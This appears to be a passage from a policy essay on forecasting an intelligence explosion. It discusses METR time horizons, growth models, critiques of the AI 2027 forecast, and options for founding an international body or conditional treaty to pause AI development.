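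Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI probably gave little or no help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but they also think the effect is getting stronger.

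The answer depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates vary a great deal. Keeping the other numbers the same gives these thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The engineers' 9% is almost exactly at the threshold at the sixfold rate, mentioned earlier in the discussion of training limits, and above the threshold at the tenfold rate. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

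In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a precise version would show only whether e was above or below zero, not its size, so it could not give a date.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that such models treat many weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. By that logic, enough first-year students would do better research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from how much work it does per chip on those tasks (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress, while if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

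An explosion needs the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations overall, in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

If x measures accumulated research, e in this model is the lower of the two returns minus 1, so its central estimate is 0.07. With k at 0.5, x would then become infinite after about 29 years. At the top of the range for efficiency, e would be 1.52 and x would become infinite after about 16 months. At the bottom, x would never become infinite. The value of k is only an example, but these results show that we can infer little about the date of an explosion from a 49% chance that it happens.

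Cunningham and colleagues argue that research could be fully automated and still slow down if discoveries became harder quickly enough. They disagree with I. J. Good, who thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though AI never does every research task. So if a company announced that AI was building its successor, a development that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses, the announcement would not settle whether an explosion had begun.

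### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A million AI researchers might achieve little if they had to share the computers that a thousand people use now. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't account for this, because the model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips they need for experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips only if the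 elasticity is above 1.

Their simplest model gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest AI models. Because those AI models kept growing, each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. With the same data, the second model gave an elasticity of about zero, meaning that extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

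The first result would allow an explosion driven by software alone. The second would almost rule one out, because an explosion would then require discoveries to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could have caused it without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

Neither result is strong evidence, because both come from 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

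A shortage of chips might also be temporary, because companies can use the money they earn from better AI to buy more chips. Progress could then keep accelerating, but only as fast as companies could build factories and power stations.

The value of e may also change. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes the first one free. The total cost halves, and improving the first stage can't reduce it further. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. Progress speeds up while the robot is picking, and anyone who estimated e from that period would predict an explosion. Progress slows down again once only the fruit on the high branches is left.

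### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these difficulties should make people doubt that there will be a singularity at all. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that growth that keeps accelerating for a long time is very rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence.

He then gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process also can't go faster than its slowest essential part, and computers run into physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms. Finally, more computing power may not bring a proportional gain in intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady improvement.

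People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept that ideas become harder to find, since the models of Tadepalli and of Cunningham and colleagues already include this. An explosion then depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Chip companies had to hire more people to do this, and the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. But most of that growth comes from buying chips and from human research, so it doesn't show that AI could sustain the growth by itself.

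Thorstad's point about steady improvement depends partly on the scale. A chess rating that rises by 100 points a year looks like steady progress, but the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues note that their test for acceleration gives the same answer whichever capability scale they use, because it depends on how much faster research becomes.

Thorstad is right to ask for strong evidence of an explosion, and an estimate of 1.07 with a range from 0.45 to 2.52 is equally poor evidence for and against one. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that growth in a finite world eventually levels off, usually well before any singularity. If AI levelled off after becoming a thousand times better, there would be no singularity in the mathematical sense, but governments would still have to cope with the thousandfold improvement.

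### METR's time horizons

METR, the non-profit that examined Anthropic, takes the simpler approach of measuring what AI models can do and following the trend, without trying to explain it. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on software and research tasks that take them from seconds to many hours, then records which of the same tasks the model completes. The model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In spring 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

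A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours may still be unable to work unsupervised for two days. If it were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about five hours and its 99% horizon only 14 minutes. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because METR needs to score them consistently. An employee who spends a month on a project has to find out what the client wants, deal with colleagues and notice when the plan has stopped making sense.

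METR is also running out of long tasks, and says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. This makes the trend least certain for the long tasks that matter most to forecasters. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

The horizon has doubled every four to seven months, according to Tadepalli's summary of METR's data. METR's January 2026 table lists a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. For the horizon to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, it would have to double about seven times.

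| Time for each doubling | Years from 16 hours to 2,000 hours | Starting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 | Late 2027 |
| Four months | 2.3 | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | 3.7 | Late 2029 |

The dates in this table differ only because they extend trends from different periods. The faster rate is a better guide if a change in 2024, such as the new methods for training models to reason step by step, permanently sped up progress, and the slower rate is better if it gave a one-off boost. None of the three dates is a date for an intelligence explosion, because an AI could complete year-long programming projects and still lack the judgement to choose good research questions.

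The change from 196 to 89 days might also mean that the doublings themselves are getting faster. Suppose each one takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes time D, the total time for infinitely many is

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10D

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, or 3.3 years if that doubling takes four months. This is the earlier growth equation in another form, with e equal to about 0.15.

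The date depends as much on the 10% as it did on e. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 6.7 years, and if each took 20% less, after 1.7 years. If every doubling took the same time, the curve would never reach infinity.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The AI Futures Project used this kind of curve in its forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. A separate timelines model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's programming better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers. One part of the model extended METR's trend, giving a large weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

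A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model's code and published a long critique in June 2025. His main objection was that the accelerating curve reaches infinity in ten times the length of its first doubling, wherever it starts. An AI with a horizon of one second would reach infinity on the same date as one with a horizon of one day, if their first doublings took equally long. The curve therefore predicted a superhuman coder within a few years almost regardless of what AI could do at the time.

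He also found little support for the 10% in the data, since METR then had only about a dozen AI models to plot and very different curves fitted them. The forecasting model assumed that AI was already speeding up research, in a way that implied slower past progress than METR had recorded. A graph its creators had shared publicly also did not match the curve in their code.

Eli Lifland, who had led the work on the model, thanked titotal and admitted and corrected several errors. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI able to do tasks of every length as well as people can would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no length at which it began to fail. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

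That is a good argument that the curve will bend upwards before AGI, provided AGI arrives. It doesn't show whether the bend has begun or how sharp it will be, and the date depends on both. Lifland also said that the team's forecasts relied partly on judgement, not only on the model's output. That makes them less vulnerable to a mistake in the code but harder for others to check, and the main advantage of having a model was that others could check it.

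In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, and they moved their forecasts earlier. Anyone who had planned around the group's dates would have had to change the plan twice in a year.

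### What the curves leave out

Anyone who extends these curves assumes that people will keep doing whatever produced the trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the number of chips with the quality of hardware and software, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, greater spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. If this continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. If spending stopped rising but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would grow only about three-million-fold.

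Spending could stop rising for reasons that have nothing to do with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Power stations take years to build. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips in a week, and trend lines fitted to the years since 2019 are based on a period without such a war.

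Governments and companies can also slow AI down deliberately. A worldwide limit on training compute would end the trend in compute the day it took effect, if everyone obeyed it. The company heads who called for a slower pace in September 2026 might agree on such a limit. A six-month pause in training would delay a company's next model by six months, but if the company kept buying chips and studying algorithms, it could catch up with much of the old trend after the pause, which makes the overall effect hard to calculate.

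Forecasts can also change the trend. AI companies pay for most of their chips with investors' money, and Cunningham and colleagues note that their budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 can therefore help companies raise money for the computers they would need to build it. If investors came to expect AGI in 2050 instead, spending would fall and the later date would become more likely. A government that expected a rival to build AGI first, in two years, might spend more on its own project or attack the rival's.

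People can also act to prevent what a frightening forecast predicts, as von Foerster and his colleagues wanted them to. They called for a "peoplo-stat", some way of controlling population size, and calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Some governments pushed for smaller families, but most parents had fewer children for their own reasons.

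## Setting up a body when the date is unknown

Governments can't wait for forecasters to agree on a date before deciding whether to found a central body. The years by which the main forecasts give a 50% chance of some form of AGI range from 2028 to 2098, and none of these dates is for an intelligence explosion.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the car, whose design governments could have changed with little trouble in 1908, when nobody could have predicted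 the air pollution it would cause.

The dilemma is worse for an intelligence explosion. Governments eventually removed lead from petrol, but they might never be able to control a project once it has a decisive strategic advantage.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also recommended keeping several options open, advice that later writers have mostly overlooked. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that flexibility costs money, and people who can't predict the harm can't tell how much flexibility to pay for. He suggests trying several approaches and making sure some of them are easy to correct. An expiry date would make a central body easier to correct,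 provided its members could still enforce that date.

### How long founding takes

The IAEA took just over three and a half years to set up, according to the dates in IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). Intelsat's interim agreement took slightly less time, but its permanent one took almost twelve years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took about 17 years. Diplomats in Geneva formed a working group on a treaty in 1980, states signed it in 1993, and the organisation opened in 1997.

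| Body | From first step to start | If work on an AI body began in January 2027 and took as long |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, interim agreement | April 1961 to August 1964 | May 2030 |
| IAEA | December 1953 to July 1957 | August 2030 |
| Intelsat, permanent agreement | April 1961 to February 1973 | November 2038 |
| Chemical weapons organisation | March 1980 to April 1997 | Early 2044 |

If an AI body took as long to set up as the IAEA did, it would open two years after the Metaculus date for "weakly general" AI and two years before the date for the stronger system. If it took as long as the chemical weapons organisation did, it would open after both of those dates and after the AI Impacts date of 2042.

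If an intelligence explosion has a 5% chance of beginning in any given year, the chance that it begins while states are still founding the body is about 17% if founding it takes as long as it did for the IAEA, and about 58% if it takes as long as it did for the chemical weapons organisation.

### Building it now

These delays are the main argument for starting at once, even with a weak body. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 discussion paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, recommends a framework convention. In this kind of treaty, states agree on aims and institutions first and add detailed duties later in protocols. The paper lists nine possible protocols. Other supporters of this approach would set deadlines for negotiating the protocols at the start, so that the convention doesn't stay vague.

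Environmental treaties show that such conventions can lead to binding limits quickly or slowly. States signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and had binding limits in force by 1989. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding targets took effect only in 2005. It helped the ozone treaty that a few companies made most of the harmful gases and could sell substitutes. AI also has only a few leading developers, but they have no substitute to sell.

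Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's AI agency, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now, until the world has the security and governance to slow down later, when it will matter most. Developing the means to do so could take years. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal for a ten-year pause in which factories would make only chips that run existing models and can't efficiently train new ones. If a government waited for an emergency before ordering such chips, the world's data centres would already be full of chips that can train new models efficiently.

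The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström would stop AI development rather than just slow it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who can't see the edge should stop, he says, because slowing from 90 to 50 km/h won't prevent the fall. This is persuasive if the edge is probably near, but stopping sacrifices much more if the edge may be hundreds of kilometres away. The forecasts leave both possibilities open.

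### MacAskill's convention for the intelligence explosion

A second approach is to agree now on what will happen when an explosion is about to begin. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention that would meet when AI crossed a threshold. A panel of leading experts would decide when that had happened, using AI test scores, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines.

The threshold should come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country, for example by withholding chip-making equipment. It should also come late enough that politicians believe an intelligence explosion is near and AI can really help the delegates.

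The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for one month when the panel declared that the threshold had been reached. During that month it would host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing a model. MacAskill expects the United States to make the final decisions, as it did on most of the UN Charter. The delegates would draft treaties on at least ten subjects, from limits on AI to the rights of digital beings.

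MacAskill's main reason is political, since AI progress speeds up gradually and an official declaration would turn it into an event that governments and the public could respond to. The month-long pause would also come when time to think was most useful, because people would understand the technology better and have better AI to advise them. They could extend the pause if a month proved too short. Think-tanks would have something definite to prepare for, and AI researchers could promise to stop work unless the United States kept its word.

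A month for ten subjects leaves three days for each, which is very little. According to *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, the conference that settled the IAEA's statute lasted over a month and dealt with only one organisation. Diplomats had been preparing for almost three years. MacAskill answers that people usually do most of the work on a constitution before the convention opens. His plan therefore depends on negotiations that would have to start now.

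In a very fast takeoff, the intelligence explosion could be well advanced before the delegates arrived. MacAskill suggests that the pause could start automatically. He also thinks a takeoff lasting days or weeks is very unlikely, and expects one to take months or a few years. If it took decades, ordinary politics could handle the problems, and the convention would do little harm.

The leader might also have too small a lead to pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the rival kept working, a month's pause would use up a third of a three-month lead, or 8% to 17% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. The invitation to the convention is meant to persuade rivals to pause too, but a government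 that expected the United States to dictate the treaties might prefer to spend the month catching up or stealing the model.

It is also unclear why the United States would obey the treaties if it soon became strong enough to ignore them. MacAskill says the country might choose to obey, or the delegates might require an international project to do all further development. The second option is better, but it brings back all the difficulties of a joint project.

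A reader who commented on the proposal raised two further problems. Governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect harm that built up gradually, or the panel might declare one too early because AI had passed some test. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose again that an explosion has a 5% chance of beginning in a given year, that the panel would recognise 90% of real ones, and that it would raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. The chance that an alarm is real is then

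(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

so about two alarms in three would be false. A needless month's pause would be a small price for a chance to prepare for a real explosion. After two of them, though, a president might refuse the third. A false alarm that started a ten-year ban would be far more expensive, so a severe measure needs a stricter trigger than a short pause does.

### Conditional treaties

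A treaty can also apply this idea to AI development by obliging states to stop it under agreed conditions. In a 2024 essay in Time, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its members, including the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once government AI safety institutes judged that AI had come "too close to loss of control".

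*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers of any model above a set amount of training compute would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their management. If the safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike the plans for MAGIC, this treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory.

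The essay suggests letting developers continue if they can show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% (one in 50,000) a year, which it gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Experience alone could not show this, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, or one year without a failure across 150,000 independent systems. Reactor engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

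*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for American legislation to restrict the use of new models in AI development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If six generations of models separated the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level, a number Häggström uses for the sake of argument, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days and the proposed law 360 to 540. Neither rule requires anyone to forecast a date, but a national law would leave foreign developers free to continue.

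States may accept a conditional duty more readily than an immediate one. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus notes, but leaders who think an intelligence explosion will never happen might promise a great deal because they don't expect to have to act on it. They might also break the promise if one did happen. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

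### Waiting for clear evidence

Waiting would let the founders design a body for the technology that actually arrived, and a frightening event might create the political will to set it up. Il Giornale's *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia* recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in the summer of 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. But they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so the crisis sped up work that had already begun.

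Clear evidence may also come too late. If an explosion took a year, and work on founding a body began on the first day and moved at the IAEA's pace, the body would open more than two and a half years after the explosion ended. Private companies would also hold some of the evidence and might not share it.

| | Explosion begins by 2030 | Explosion begins around 2045 | No explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
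| Build now | A weak body exists, with some staff and contacts | The body has had time to gain skill and powers, but its rules may be out of date | States pay for a body they may not need, though it could still deal with ordinary AI accidents |
| Agree on triggers | States can act quickly if they agreed in time and someone notices | States have had time to rehearse, but must keep the thresholds current | The cost is low unless false alarms are frequent or gradual harm goes unnoticed |
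| Wait | States almost certainly act too late | The design fits the technology, but states still need several years after the warning | States avoid the cost and the danger of a powerful body |

Waiting is best only if there is no intelligence explosion, or if one comes slowly enough for states to set up a body after they see it. The other two approaches, a trigger and a permanent body, work better together. A trigger is useless if nobody is measuring AI, and a permanent body could take those measurements without holding strong powers before the trigger is met.

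The treaty banning all nuclear tests has worked somewhat like this. It can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years after its adoption some still haven't. But its preparatory commission already runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI body would have a harder start, because earthquake sensors can pick up a test in another country, while measuring an unreleased model requires its developer's permission.

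### How anyone would know

States that rely on a trigger do not have to agree on when an intelligence explosion will come, but they do have to agree on how they would recognise one. The Finnish-Norwegian call published by the President of the Republic of Finland proposes a body that would convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, but nobody has found a measure of capability as easy to check as the number of states that have ratified a treaty.

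Training compute is the easiest to measure. But Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for regulating models above 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. At the recent fivefold yearly growth in compute, the lowest and highest thresholds are almost six years apart, so the proposals still disagree about timing. Developers have already passed all four thresholds.

Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but their results can depend on how the tester words the questions. Low scores are also easier to interpret than high ones. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help an amateur make a weapon, but one that can may still be of little practical help. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, therefore wants tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make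 a biological weapon with AI. Time horizons avoid some of these problems, but METR's tasks are already too short to measure the best models.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes perplexity, alongside other tests, as the basis for shared thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then

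perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly, so regulators could see a model approaching a threshold. They would have to test every company's models on the same secret text, since a model that had seen the text in training would do better. A model could also become more dangerous without its perplexity changing. For example, it might become much better at AI research if a company gave it better tools or more time to think.

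Measuring the pace of AI research would be the most direct test of whether an intelligence explosion was under way. METR's study of Anthropic is the best attempt so far, but it took eleven weeks and required privileged access. If an explosion lasted six months, a study of that length would take up more than two-fifths of it, even if it began on the first day.

Someone also has to declare that AI has crossed the threshold. Safety institutes may be able to examine secret models only in their own countries, so the American institute would largely decide whether an American model triggered the treaty. An international panel would be more independent but would depend on the same institutes for evidence.

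Recent statements suggest how hard the panel's decision could be. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. In November, Amodei wrote that today's AI can't yet build its successor without people. Both may be right. If a treaty's only test had been "when AI begins to improve itself", the panel could have cited Kilpatrick to declare an explosion or Amodei to deny one.
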